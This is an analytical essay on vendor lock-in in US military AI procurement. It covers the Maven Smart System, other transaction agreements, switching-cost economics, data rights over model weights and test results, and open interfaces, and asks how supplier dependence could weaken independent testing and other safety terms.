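# Vendor lock-in in defense AI procurement and its effect on safety standards

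## How the Pentagon buys AI, and why dependence on a supplier might lower safety standards

Vendor lock-in is a buyer's dependence on a supplier because leaving would cost more than staying on worse terms. In commercial software, where the problem is an old one, worse terms usually mean a higher price. The US military gets its AI from a small number of companies, and some of that AI helps soldiers and analysts pick targets, so the terms also include how well the system was tested and what happens when it is wrong. The question is what safety standards the military can demand from a supplier it cannot do without.

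The Maven Smart System is one case where dependence on a supplier might lower safety standards. Palantir, a data analytics company, built the platform to combine military data and support targeting and command. A Pentagon official put the number of users at over 100,000, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The department's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" data systems, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to US forces and their allies, as Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. If the government wanted an outside team to test the next version and Palantir refused, the government could either go without the test or start moving 100,000 people to another system.

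### The buyers and the three layers

No single office buys AI for the Department of Defense, which since a 2025 executive order has also called itself the Department of War. The Army, Navy and Air Force buy for themselves. So do agencies such as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which checks federal agencies for Congress, covers four defense purchases that give an idea of the range. The Army was buying computer vision to improve targeting on its XM-30 combat vehicle and, under the name Project Linchpin, shared AI infrastructure and testing services. The Air Force had a chatbot, NIPRGPT. The NGA had its own Maven program, which scans imagery for potential targets that people then assess. (That program and Palantir's Maven Smart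 System both descend from Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, but they are different things.)

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) buys AI for the whole department. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four developers of AI models, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). A month later the deputy secretary put the office under the department's research and engineering chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and in November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. The Maven Smart System is part of the office, though Pentagon spokespersons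 would not confirm who runs the program when Vincent (2026) asked them for *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

These buyers have had little common guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that neither the department nor any of the services had rules specific to buying AI. By May 2025 the CDAO had a draft decision aid in internal review, and the services were still waiting for the department to act first. Officials at every agency in the 2026 audit told GAO that they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. The department was also not systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, including good contract clauses. So a company may sell to several Pentagon offices that don't know what terms the others got.

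The Pentagon buys AI in three layers. The bottom layer is computing infrastructure, which consists of processors, cloud services and the secure networks that host everything else. The next layer is the AI model itself, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The platform layer is the software that connects a model to military data, users and workflows, such as the Maven Smart System. One company can supply more than one layer, and users often have access to a model only through another company's platform.

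A department can depend heavily on a supplier in one layer and hardly at all in another. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal for commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini alone and added ChatGPT and Grok the following August. When the new models arrived, an official told Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, that the department would keep building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". The official's stated reason was long-term flexibility, not safety.

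### Four ways to buy

How the Pentagon buys AI largely determines who writes the terms and where disputes are heard. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, an account of the Pentagon's AI deals, procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026) argues that nobody can tell whether a limit on military AI is enforceable without knowing which kind of agreement contains it.

Most federal buying runs under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook of standard clauses and procedures. The agency writes the requirements, and much of the rest of the contract comes from the FAR. The government keeps powers that ordinary customers lack, such as ordering changes to the work or ending the contract for its own convenience. A contractor with a grievance submits a claim to the contracting officer, the official who administers the contract for the government. If the officer denies the claim, the contractor can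 appeal to an agency board of contract appeals or go to the Court of Federal Claims, under the procedure that the Department of Justice's *The Contract Disputes Act* describes. The standard disputes clause, which most government contracts must include, requires the contractor to keep working during the dispute, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. This is valuable to a buyer worried about dependence, because the supplier cannot lawfully withdraw its software during a dispute. The procedure is much less useful to a supplier that objects to how the military is using its product. Tillipman notes that the remedy is usually money and comes months or years after the contested use.

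Ordering under an existing contract is quicker than negotiating a new one. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, keeps catalogs of preapproved vendors known as the Federal Supply Schedules, and departments have standing contracts of their own. These orders can be large. Edwards (2026), in *Accenture Federal Services Wins CDAO Task Order for WDP*, reports one worth up to $821 million over five years for integration work on the Pentagon's War Data Platform. Whoever negotiated the parent contract has already set most of the terms, and the ordering office has limited room to add to them.

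The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to buy a generative AI tool for drafting disaster plans. Its officials told GAO that this saved time but that they could not require the vendor to test the product after the award. The agency was hardly locked in, since it has now retired the tool. It could not require the test because of how it bought the tool, and a missing test in a defense contract may have the same explanation. Disputes over orders follow the same claims procedure, except when they concern the terms of a Schedule contract. SmallGovCon's *Claim Under VA FSS Task Order Should Have Gone To GSA* summarizes a board ruling that such a claim goes to GSA's contracting officer, not to the office that placed the order.

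Much AI is sold as an ordinary commercial product with a license, and since 2025 presidential orders have pushed agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable. In these purchases, the agency usually negotiates from the supplier's standard license, but it can still refuse the deal. GAO reports that the Army turned down a proposal for the XM-30's targeting software that would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in license fees.

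If the government buys the license directly under a FAR contract, a dispute goes through the claims procedure. The process is less clear when the model comes inside another company's platform, as Claude did when it ran on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. In such arrangements, Tillipman writes, a separate commercial agreement between the platform company and the model developer may govern how the military can use the model. If the government isn't a party to that agreement, a dispute over it is between the two companies.

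Other transaction (OT) agreements are generally outside the FAR. Congress first allowed the Pentagon to use them in 1989, for research, and later extended them to prototypes and production. They appeal to companies that would otherwise avoid government work because of its accounting rules, its slowness or its claims on their intellectual property. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) describes the two sides as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". They can change or omit clauses that an ordinary contract must contain, including those on audits, intellectual property, termination and disputes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply, so disputes follow whatever procedure the agreement sets out. A FAR contractor has a duty to keep working during a dispute, but a supplier under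 an OT agreement has that duty only if the agreement includes it. The Association of Corporate Counsel (2025) lists laws that still apply, including the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, and the Tucker Act, which allows certain suits against it.

The Pentagon buys much of its AI through other transactions (OTs), including the CDAO's four agreements of July 2025. According to GAO, defense commitments through prototype and production OTs grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025, the Secretary of Defense made OTs the default for programs on the department's software pathway. The law still limits OTs to research, prototypes and the production that follows a successful prototype. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) suggests Congress could loosen that limit.

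The step from prototype to production may matter most for safety terms. If companies competed for the prototype, the department can give the winner the production work without a new competition. The department's OT guide, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), recommends competition partly because it "gives the government leverage in negotiations". If the government fails to get a term while several companies are bidding, it could struggle to get it from the one that remains. Officials can return to the standard clauses by using a FAR contract for production, as 10 of the 18 weapon programs that GAO examined planned to do. Officials gave a better view of contractors' costs as one reason.

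### What a safety term looks like

Safety terms are contract terms that require testing, transparency or guarantees about how an AI system behaves.

A testing term might require an independent team to test the system before anyone fields it. The White House budget office described a fairly demanding version in April 2025. According to GAO's summary of that guidance, agencies should conduct independent evaluations with data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles as closely as possible what the system will encounter in use. Suppliers have reasons to resist such a test, since it takes time and may reveal weaknesses they would rather fix quietly.

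Transparency terms give the buyer information that the supplier would otherwise keep, such as logs of what the system did and notice when a new version replaces the old one. Notice matters because agencies often buy AI as a service, which the supplier continues to run and update after the sale. Tests of one version are weak evidence about the next, and without notice the buyer may not know that the version has changed.

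In a guarantee, the supplier promises a level of performance and accepts a consequence for missing it. For example, the maker of an image-recognition model might promise that the model will miss no more than 5% of the vehicles in an agreed set of images, and agree to retrain it at the maker's own expense if it misses more. Without a figure like this, the buyer has little to enforce. NGA officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get the technology quickly, and that they then could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They have been adding performance requirements ahead of the follow-on contracts.

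### The argument from dependence

Because the military mostly rents its AI, Toh and Mullins argue, it has limited capacity to control and oversee the models and data that guide its operations. Spelled out as a claim about lock-in and safety terms, the worry needs four premises:

1. AI suppliers become costly to replace.
2. A supplier that is costly to replace can refuse terms.
3. The government wants stricter safety terms than the supplier offers.
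4. Without those terms, the systems in use are less safe.

If all four are true, dependence on suppliers leaves the military with less safe AI than it would have if it could credibly threaten to leave them. The argument needs all four, though lock-in may cause other problems even if one is false.

Switching costs are everything a buyer must spend or give up to change suppliers, including retraining, retesting and lost operating time. There is no reason to expect these costs to be the same for a chatbot on GenAI.mil as for a platform that has absorbed half a dozen older systems.

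High switching costs alone do not give a supplier enough leverage to refuse the Pentagon. Leverage is the ability to get a term accepted because the other side would lose more by refusing it than by granting it. A company that earns a large part of its revenue from the Pentagon also has something to lose, and the Pentagon can end contracts at will and help write the law.

The argument assumes that the government is more cautious than its suppliers, which is easy to overlook because it seems natural for a customer. In 2026 the Pentagon began requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use", meaning no limits on use beyond those in law, and it broke with Anthropic over limits that the company insisted on keeping. But limits on use are separate from tests and error rates. A department could reject every restriction a vendor places on its missions and still want to know how often the model mistakes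 a bus for a missile launcher.

The last premise is that safety terms affect what the forces do after the contract is signed. Leaving the terms out makes military AI less safe only if including them would have changed which systems the forces use or how they use them. It might not have, because an untested system can still work well, and a commander in a hurry can field one that failed its tests.

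## Switching costs and bargaining power

The Pentagon is locked in to Palantir only if a usable rival exists and switching costs stop the department from choosing it. The Maven Smart System has more than 100,000 users, but that alone does not show lock-in. The department may stay with Palantir because it likes the product or because nobody else sells anything comparable.

### Lock-in, monopoly and satisfaction

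Let *d* be the amount by which a rival's offer beats the current supplier's, counting everything the buyer cares about, including price, quality and safety terms. Let *S* be the switching cost. If *d* is zero or negative, the buyer is satisfied and stays by choice. If *d* is larger than *S*, the buyer leaves. If *d* is positive but no larger than *S*, the buyer stays on worse terms than the rival offers. Under a monopoly, *d* is undefined because there is no rival offer.

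A satisfied buyer can also have a high switching cost. Its supplier could worsen the terms by almost *S* before the buyer had a reason to leave. Because a buyer can be dependent before its terms worsen, a lack of complaints is weak evidence against dependence. But lock-in is "seldom absolute", as Farrell and Klemperer (2006) write in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economic theory. Even a heavily invested customer will leave if the terms get bad enough.

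Lock-in and monopoly call for different remedies. In *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, a policy paper from early 2024, Eyre put Nvidia's share of the AI chip design market at 80 to 95 percent. Software that runs on any chip can reduce lock-in, but it does little for a buyer who has few other chips to choose from. The market for AI models is less concentrated, since the Pentagon signed agreements with four developers in July 2025. If one of them refuses a test, monopoly is unlikely to be the reason, at least on unclassified networks. On classified networks, buyers may have far fewer choices and can face both lock-in and monopoly.

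### What changes after the first contract

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) traces switching costs to investments that a customer makes in its current seller and would have to repeat for a new one. These range from small investments, such as learning a program's menus, to large ones, such as rewriting an agency's software to run on one company's machines.

In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer discuss, two identical companies compete for one customer over two years. Serving the customer costs either company $100 a year, and changing companies costs the customer $30. In the second year, the company that won the first can charge just under $130, because its rival would lose money charging less than $100 and the customer would pay another $30 to switch. Both companies anticipate this, so they compete for the first year until the price falls to $70. (In general,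 the prices are *c* − *s* and then *c* + *s*, where *c* is the yearly cost and *s* is the switching cost.) The customer pays $200 in total, the same as with no switching cost.

AI companies have made cheap first offers to the US government. Google offered agencies its Gemini models for less than $0.50 per agency for a year, according to Neowin's *Microsoft joins rivals in offering steep tech discounts to US government*. This fits the switching-cost model, although a company might charge so little for other reasons, such as matching its competitors' prices.

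If the model were complete, the government would have little to complain about, because the early discount would offset the later markup. Farrell and Klemperer think the outcome is usually worse, and they point out that a seller can exploit a locked-in customer with low quality as well as high prices. The Pentagon might get a low price in the first year and then find in the third that the supplier won't allow an outside test. The discount doesn't make up for the missing test unless somebody spends the savings on safety.

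Economists use the term "hold-up" for when one party waits until the other has made investments that are only useful within the relationship, and then demands better terms. Writing every future term into the first contract could protect against this, but that is hard for AI because nobody knows today which tests a model released in two years will need. The two sides must settle the missing terms later, when one of them may have much less choice.

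Oliver Williamson used the phrase "fundamental transformation" for how competition changes once a bidder wins the contract. In a 1985 passage that Farrell and Klemperer quote, he described how the winner gains an advantage over other bidders from assets that are specific to the transaction. Oliver Hart gave UBS the example of a coal mine that wants a power plant next door. Many power companies could build the plant, but once one of them has, the mine has to deal mainly with that company.

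Hold-up can run in both directions. An AI developer that has hired cleared staff and adapted its model for classified networks can't easily use those investments elsewhere, and the Pentagon could exploit that by demanding new terms.

### Did federal buyers stay with their old suppliers?

Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, looked for lock-in among the mainframe computers that federal agencies bought between 1972 and 1983. He compared the government's computer inventories from one year to the next to work out what each office had bought and what it already owned. He included only offices that had systems from at most one vendor before the purchase, so there was no doubt about who the incumbent was. This left 559 to 613 purchases, depending on how he treated two companies that had sold off their computer businesses.

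His statistical model, a multinomial logit, gave each of the five largest vendors a score for each purchase, based on the office's history with that vendor and what the office needed. The model then converted the scores into probabilities of winning, with each extra point multiplying a vendor's odds by about 2.7.

In one of Greenstein's main estimates, already having a system on site multiplied a non-IBM vendor's odds against a competitor by about 18, other things equal (a coefficient of 2.9). The amount of equipment the office had from the vendor mostly made no clear difference. Greenstein pointed out that this is what one would expect if most of the switching cost came from one-time work, such as setting up an operating system and training the staff.

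IBM did worse. Only 56 percent of the offices with only IBM systems bought IBM again, while private companies in industry surveys stayed with IBM about 90 percent of the time. Greenstein found that much of the difference came from IBM's own product line, although many people at the time blamed Congress, where an influential member, Jack Brooks, was thought to favor IBM's competitors. Many offices had old 1400-series machines, which did not upgrade easily to the newer 360 and 370 families. Those offices faced a difficult conversion whether or not they stayed with IBM, and IBM got no measurable advantage from being the incumbent. Offices that had a 360 or 370 returned to IBM about as often as other vendors' customers returned to those vendors.

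Greenstein acknowledged that he could not distinguish lock-in from satisfaction with his data, since a vendor that knows an office and serves it well will also keep winning. The IBM comparison helps a little because it holds the vendor fixed and varies compatibility, but the offices with newer machines may have had needs that IBM's products met best. In a later article, *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors* (1997), Greenstein identified operating systems and application software as the main sources of switching costs. He also argued that buyers partly choose how dependent to become through everyday decisions about programming and maintenance.

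### The Agriculture Department and the $112 million

NetChoice (2023), a technology trade association that has counted Google among its members, wrote that the government bought Microsoft Office to avoid "perceived costs to switch" and spent $112 million more than Google Workspace would have cost. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure, names the Department of Agriculture as the buyer, and presents the case as a lesson for the Pentagon.

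GAO's decision on that purchase, *Westwind Computer Products, Inc* (2021), does not include the $112 million figure, and the public version omits even the order's estimated value. Bright and colleagues cite a different GAO report, on the modernization of the department's farm programs. The decision gives a good account of how an agency argues that it can't leave a vendor.

In August 2021 the department asked for quotations for office software, limited to Microsoft products. Westwind, a small business that wanted to offer Google Workspace, protested. The department replied that it had about 122,500 users in roughly 7,500 field offices and that moving them would take at least three years, or four because so many people were working from home. Its existing licenses would run out on September 30, about five weeks after it asked for quotations. The department also argued that Microsoft's products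 would let it meet new cybersecurity requirements on time, so a security standard became one of its reasons not to switch.

GAO upheld the protest. An agency may restrict a purchase like this to one brand only if its research shows that other products don't meet its needs and can't be modified to do so. The department's justification was essentially that it already used Microsoft. Its research did not assess Google Workspace, but it did include the work of moving servers and staff computers to new operating systems. Westwind answered that Workspace runs in a web browser and requires no such move. GAO recommended that the department either justify the restriction properly or open the purchase to competition.

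The $112 million figure comes from an advocacy group, and GAO did not find that the department had compared the two products and made a sensible choice to pay more to stay. If the figure is right, the department thought switching would cost at least that much. The supplier has the same leverage even if the department was wrong, because a buyer that believes it can't leave won't make a convincing threat to do so.

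A rival can offer to pay part of the cost of switching. Google gave federal agencies a 71 percent discount on Workspace, which TechSpot describes as a challenge to Microsoft's dominance.

### What the military would have to do again

Military AI has all the switching costs of office software and several more. Bright and colleagues, who include engineers at a software company and a Navy warfare center, sort AI lock-in by what ties the customer to the vendor. The tie may be data the customer has labeled and stored in one vendor's formats, a model that works well only with the vendor's tools or chips, or a platform that connects to other systems through the vendor's interfaces. It may also be staff who have spent years learning one company's products and would be slower with another's. Eyre adds the fees cloud companies charge customers to move their data out.

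Security approval takes more time and money. A product has to pass a security review before an agency can use it on its networks, so a rival that hasn't passed is not yet a real alternative, however good its model is. According to Bright and colleagues, classification also limits how far officials can try out other products or share their experience with other programs, and few companies have enough cleared staff. The armed forces can't switch off a system they depend on while they install the next one, so they may have to run and pay for both at once.

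Retesting is a switching cost because evidence about the safety of one model tells the buyer little about another. Suppose an image-recognition model misses 4 percent of vehicles in the government's tests, mostly when there is snow on the ground. A rival model might also miss 4 percent, but mostly vehicles under camouflage nets. A unit in the desert would be much worse off with the second model. The government can reuse its test images and procedures if it owns them, but it needs new results. Users also have to relearn when to distrust the system. Bright and colleagues make a similar point about language models, whose users get used to a model's quirks and how often it makes things up. That familiarity does not carry over to the next model.

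Stricter safety standards can make a buyer more dependent on its current supplier. If every new model needs $15 million of testing before a unit can use it, leaving a supplier whose model has already passed costs an extra $15 million.

But a supplier's own updates may also need new tests, which the customer must pay for even if it stays with that supplier. In that case, only the extra cost of testing a rival's model counts as a switching cost. The offices with old IBM machines were in a similar position, and IBM had no advantage there. So a major update may be a good time for the government to ask for better terms, if it learns of the update early enough to test the alternatives.

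### When the threat to leave is credible

Suppose the government wants a clause that allows independent testing. The clause is worth $30 million to the government and would cost the supplier $10 million. The supplier would lose $50 million in profit if the government left. A rival offers an equally good system, with the clause, at the same price.

If switching costs $80 million, a government that switches to gain a clause worth $30 million ends up $50 million worse off than if it had stayed without the clause. The supplier can work this out too, so it doesn't expect the government to leave. It therefore refuses the clause, even though it would lose $50 million of profit if the government left.

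In this example, the clause is worth $30 million to the government, so its threat to change suppliers is credible only if the switch costs less than that. If the switch costs $20 million, the government gains $10 million by leaving. The supplier would rather give up $10 million than lose $50 million, so it yields and the government doesn't have to switch.

That threshold depends on what else is in dispute. A government that wanted several improvements worth $90 million together could credibly threaten to leave even if switching cost $80 million. A buyer that has not yet committed to a supplier can also turn down a bad offer at little cost, as the Army did with the license for the XM-30, a vehicle still in development.

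A government can also try to make its threats to switch vendors credible by promising in advance to ignore switching costs. Many people believed that the General Services Administration did this in the 1970s, when it compared bids for computers without systematically counting the cost of switching. Agencies complained about unnecessary switching, but Cabral and Greenstein (1990) showed in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* that the policy could still save the government money. An incumbent with lower costs than its rival can charge the rival's cost plus the cost of switching when buyers count that cost, but has to bid close to the rival's cost when they commit to ignoring it. Some offices then switch even though it costs more than it saves, but the others pay less.

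Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how many offices start out with the more expensive supplier. In one simulation, half of them did, and the best policy was to count only about a fifth of the switching cost. But in the model, the computers are identical and only cost matters. A promise to replace a targeting system during a conflict, whatever the disruption, would be much harder to believe.

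### Why not just pay for the clause?

Even at a switching cost of $80 million, the government can pay for the clause instead of relying on threats. The clause costs the supplier $10 million and is worth $30 million to the government, so any price in between leaves both sides better off. At $20 million, each gains $10 million.

The same reasoning applies when switching costs $20 million. The supplier could again offer the clause for a fee, but it couldn't charge more than $20 million, because above that the government would do better to leave. So the contract includes the clause in both cases. Being locked in costs the government up to $10 million more but doesn't change how well anyone tests the system. This is a serious objection to the argument from dependence, because if such deals always went through, lock-in would raise the government's costs without making the system less safe.

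The deal can fail if the buyer can't verify quality. The supplier might take the money and then give the testers a specially prepared version, or too little time with the real one. If the government thinks there is only a one-in-four chance of an honest test, and a dishonest one is worth nothing, the clause is worth $7.5 million to it. Honest testing still costs the supplier $10 million, so no price suits both. Farrell and Klemperer argue more generally that fixing future prices doesn't solve the problem when future quality is hard to put in a contract. A rival's promise may be no easier to check, but a buyer with low switching costs can punish a supplier by leaving once it discovers the poor quality, which gives the supplier a reason to keep its word.

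Budgets can also prevent the deal. Greenstein noted that agencies can't freely move capital funds between projects, so a dollar in one budget may not be worth the same as a dollar in another. A program office with $5 million to spare can't buy the clause, even though the government as a whole would gain from it. The same office might also struggle to find $20 million for a switch, and then its threat to leave would fail too. Such an office has leverage only if it can cover the switching cost from its own budget.

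Finally, many of the people who would benefit from the clause don't take part in the negotiation. Suppose the program office receives only $8 million of the clause's $30 million value, because it has fewer failures to explain and repair. The other $22 million goes to soldiers in other units, allied forces and civilians who live near a target. An office that considers only its own interests will not pay $10 million for the clause. If it could switch vendors for less than $8 million, it could still get the clause for free by threatening to leave. If switching costs more than that, the office neither threatens to leave nor pays, and nobody runs the test, even though its total value is three times its cost.

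## Data rights and open interfaces

An office that can pay for an outside test may still have no right to give the model to the testers. That depends on its data rights, which are the government's legal permission to use, change and share a contractor's technical data and software. Data rights also affect the cost of switching suppliers, because a new supplier may need the old one's files to take over the work.

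### Who paid, and what the government gets

The current defense rules are in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, which took effect on February 1, 2026. The contractor keeps ownership of what it develops and grants the government a license. The scope of the license depends mainly on who paid for the development.

| Class of rights | When it usually applies | What the government may do |
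|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government paid for everything | Use it and share it for any purpose |
| Government purpose | Both sides paid | Use it freely inside the government and share it outside for government purposes, including a new competition |
| Limited (technical data) or restricted (software) | The contractor paid for everything | Use it inside the government and share it outside only in a few listed situations |
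| Commercial license | The company also offers the software to the public | Whatever the license allows |

Government purpose rights normally last five years and then become unlimited rights. Under restricted rights, which are much narrower, the government can run a program on only one computer at a time unless the contract provides otherwise.

Officials apply the funding test to the smallest part of a product they can practicably separate, so the government can have different rights to different parts of one system. Money that a company charges to overhead counts as private, even though government contracts help pay for overhead. The government gets unlimited rights to some things no matter who paid for the product, including the software manuals a contract requires and the results of tests it specifies.

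The government and a vendor can negotiate other terms, but contracting officers generally can't require bidders to give up rights in privately funded software to win a contract. The classes of rights don't cover software ordered from the Federal Supply Schedules, and they don't automatically apply to other transaction (OT) agreements, so they are of little help in determining what the Pentagon can do with the models covered by its four OTs of July 2025.

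### Weights, labels, logs and test results

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. The rules' definition of software covers source code, algorithms and related material that would let someone reproduce the software. It excludes databases and doesn't mention weights. Weights seem closer to software, but a lawyer could argue that a long list of numbers is data. The classification could matter for a privately funded model, because the one-computer rule doesn't apply to limited rights in data.

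The question matters less for a model like Gemini or Claude, which a company built with its own money and sells to the public. The government gets a commercial license to such a model.

Weights that a company has tuned on government data are harder to classify. Suppose a company spent $100 million on an image-recognition model, and the government pays it $2 million to tune the model on military imagery. Some tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. Because the government paid for all of the adapter, it would normally have unlimited rights in it, but the adapter is useless without the original model.

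Other tuning methods change the original weights throughout, leaving no separate part that the government paid for, so the whole model looks like a product of mixed funding. That would give the government the right to pass a $100 million model to other contractors in return for $2 million of tuning. The company would be unlikely to accept this. It could negotiate a special license or argue that the tuned model is still a commercial product, because software keeps that status after a "minor modification". The earlier standard clause, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), defined that phrase to include changes of a type that companies customarily make for commercial customers. Tuning probably qualifies, since AI companies also do it for private customers.

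Training labels are the tags that people attach to examples, such as "truck" or "launcher" on an image. If the government pays for the labeling, it should usually get unlimited rights in the labels. But those rights don't guarantee it a copy, so the contract has to list the labels among the things the company must deliver. If the contract omits them, a standard clause on deferred ordering lets the government order data generated under the contract until three years after it accepts the work.

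Prompts and logs record what users asked the system and what it answered. The standard classes cover software and technical data and fit these records poorly, so the contract needs to specify who keeps them and whether the company may train on them. Overlooking rights to outputs can limit how an agency uses them. Federal Emergency Management Agency officials told GAO, for example, that they couldn't share a damage-assessment model's results with other federal and state agencies because they hadn't obtained certain data rights when they awarded the contract.

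Data rights are easiest to settle for test results. If the contract requires the test, the government normally gets unlimited rights in the results and can show them to another program or an outside expert. If the company ran the test on its own initiative, the government may get only what the company chooses to share. A buyer of a commercial product should also have its rights to test results written into the license, because its rights come from that license.

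### An outside laboratory and a rival

Suppose the government wants an independent laboratory to measure how often the tuned model misses vehicles in snow. The laboratory has to run the model on test images and report the results, but it doesn't need the source code or the training data.

If the government has unlimited or government purpose rights, it can give the laboratory a copy, though government purpose rights require it to bind the laboratory to confidentiality first. Restricted rights may also be enough, because the Department of War allows an independent support contractor to use restricted-rights software when helping the government oversee a program, as long as the contractor has no ties to the supplier or the supplier's direct competitors. The contractor can't reverse engineer the software. The laboratory could still count missed vehicles under that restriction, but it might not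 be able to study the weights to find out why the model missed them. The one-computer rule could also make a large test very slow.

Under a commercial license, the laboratory can test the model only as the license permits. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the government has no copy to give the laboratory, which then needs an account, enough time and some assurance that it is testing the version soldiers use. None of this requires the government to own the model. For an outside test, a modest license term granting this access can be more useful than broad rights in files the company never delivers.

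A rival that takes over the existing system needs far more, including the weights, the code, the documentation and permission to change them. The government must therefore hold government purpose rights or better in all the important parts. Under restricted rights, the government can let another contractor fix faults or connect the software to other programs, but it can't give that contractor the system to run as its own product.

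A rival that brings its own model needs less, because it can start from the government's images, labels, and tests, and a description of how the old model exchanged data with the rest of the system. This fits the view of officials from some of the more established AI programs, who told GAO that the government should care more about owning data than acquiring algorithms.

### Five weapon programs without enough rights

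The military has dealt with missing data rights in weapons for much longer than in AI. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) examined five systems already in service: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker combat vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. Auditors read the programs' plans and contract documents and interviewed program officials and maintainers. They chose systems with data rights problems that GAO or others had already reported, so the audit can't show how common such problems are.

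Defense policy requires every program to have an intellectual property strategy, a plan for getting the data and rights it will need over the system's life. Of five programs, the F/A-18 had no strategy, and the other four had strategies that each lacked at least one required element. The F-35 program released its strategy in July 2025, eleven years after GAO recommended that it write one.

All five programs depended on the original manufacturers for some maintenance. F/A-18 maintainers had tried for more than a decade to get the rights to certain radio frequency cables and resorted to taking cables from grounded aircraft. When a crane's hydraulic motor broke on a Littoral Combat Ship, the repair contractor wouldn't finish the job without the manufacturer present. The ship waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick. The Army failed to get unlimited rights for the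 basic Stryker vehicle and in 2024 set up a five-year support contract with its manufacturer, without competition, for about $534 million.

GAO also summarizes a Pentagon survey of more than 200 programs. Half of those that responded had gaps in data or rights that hindered competition or the government's own maintenance. Nearly half reported that the price for the missing data, software or rights wasn't fair and reasonable.

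The Army did better when it bought a new gun system for the Stryker. It gave bidders credit for offering more data rights and obtained a complete technical package for the weapon and its integration with the vehicle. The Pentagon's intellectual property specialists told GAO that programs have the most leverage early in the acquisition process. Hold-up theory predicts the same, and there is no obvious reason AI would be different.

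F/A-18 officials rejected 80 percent of data deliveries because the contractor had marked them improperly. An AI program that buys labels and model documentation would also need someone to check the files' contents and the restrictions marked on them.

The repair findings are less relevant to AI. A ship may need the same spare part for decades, but the government is more likely to replace an old model than to repair it. One General Services Administration official told GAO that today's AI market resembles the search engine market of the early 2000s, and warned against committing to the next AltaVista. If a better model comes out every few months, rights in the old one lose value quickly. The findings are more relevant to a platform with years of connections to other systems, which the government is more likely to keep.

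The audit is mainly about cost and delay. It gives good evidence that missing data rights make the military dependent on suppliers, but only indirect evidence that this dependence lowers safety standards. The problem could be worse for AI in one way, because a buyer of a hosted model may have nothing to inspect, while mechanics can at least take a vehicle apart.

Even experienced AI buyers have trouble deciding which rights to ask for. Officials of the NGA's Maven program struggled to determine what they needed before an award to keep later competition open. They reported holding a two-day data rights summit, where legal, program and contracting staff discussed the problem and possible contract language. Afterward, they told GAO they still needed training on intellectual property clauses for AI contracts. They also reported writing more specific terms on data ownership and data rights into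 later contracts.

That suggests weak terms may have a cause unrelated to lock-in. A buyer that doesn't know which rights it needs may fail to get them even from a supplier it could easily replace.

### Are interfaces the real problem?

Sankar, Dohrman and Zimmerman (2024) argue in *The Military's Insistence on Owning Commercial Intellectual Property is Limiting Innovation* that the Pentagon confuses intellectual property rights with protection against lock-in. All three worked for defense software companies when they wrote it, Sankar as Palantir's chief technology officer, Zimmerman as a Palantir strategist, and Dohrman as chief executive of Tangram Flex. They acknowledge a direct interest in contracting outcomes. Government purpose rights in Palantir's core code, for example, would let the Pentagon give that code to competitors for government work.

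In their view, switching is expensive because of proprietary interfaces, not proprietary code. Whoever owns the code, the government can require published interfaces and a way to export its data. Owning the source code would help less than officials expect, they argue, because the military would probably need more skilled staff to change and test it in a crisis. Demands for broad rights also lead some companies to stay away and others to create a special government version, which then misses later improvements. (For a safety tester, a frozen version has one advantage, since last year's results still apply to it.)

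In the modular open systems approach, designers divide a system into parts that connect through published interfaces, so the buyer can replace one part without replacing the rest. In a targeting system, the interface might require a recognition model to accept images in a given format and return a list of objects, each with a location and a confidence score. The buyer can then use any model that does this. Congress made the approach mandatory for major defense programs in 2017, as Sankar and colleagues note, and extended the requirement to other defense programs in 2021, in both cases only to the extent practicable. Another statute, quoted by GAO, requires major systems' sustainment plans to cover technical data, software and modular open systems together. Congress evidently did not think open interfaces made data rights unnecessary.

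Sankar and colleagues' best example is the F-35. They write that the government had the data rights it wanted but still faced a $500 million bill for Lockheed Martin to export the data. The program's executive called the problem one of "data delivery". GAO's audit supports this point because it found that F-35 staff had to use the contractor's systems to see current technical data.

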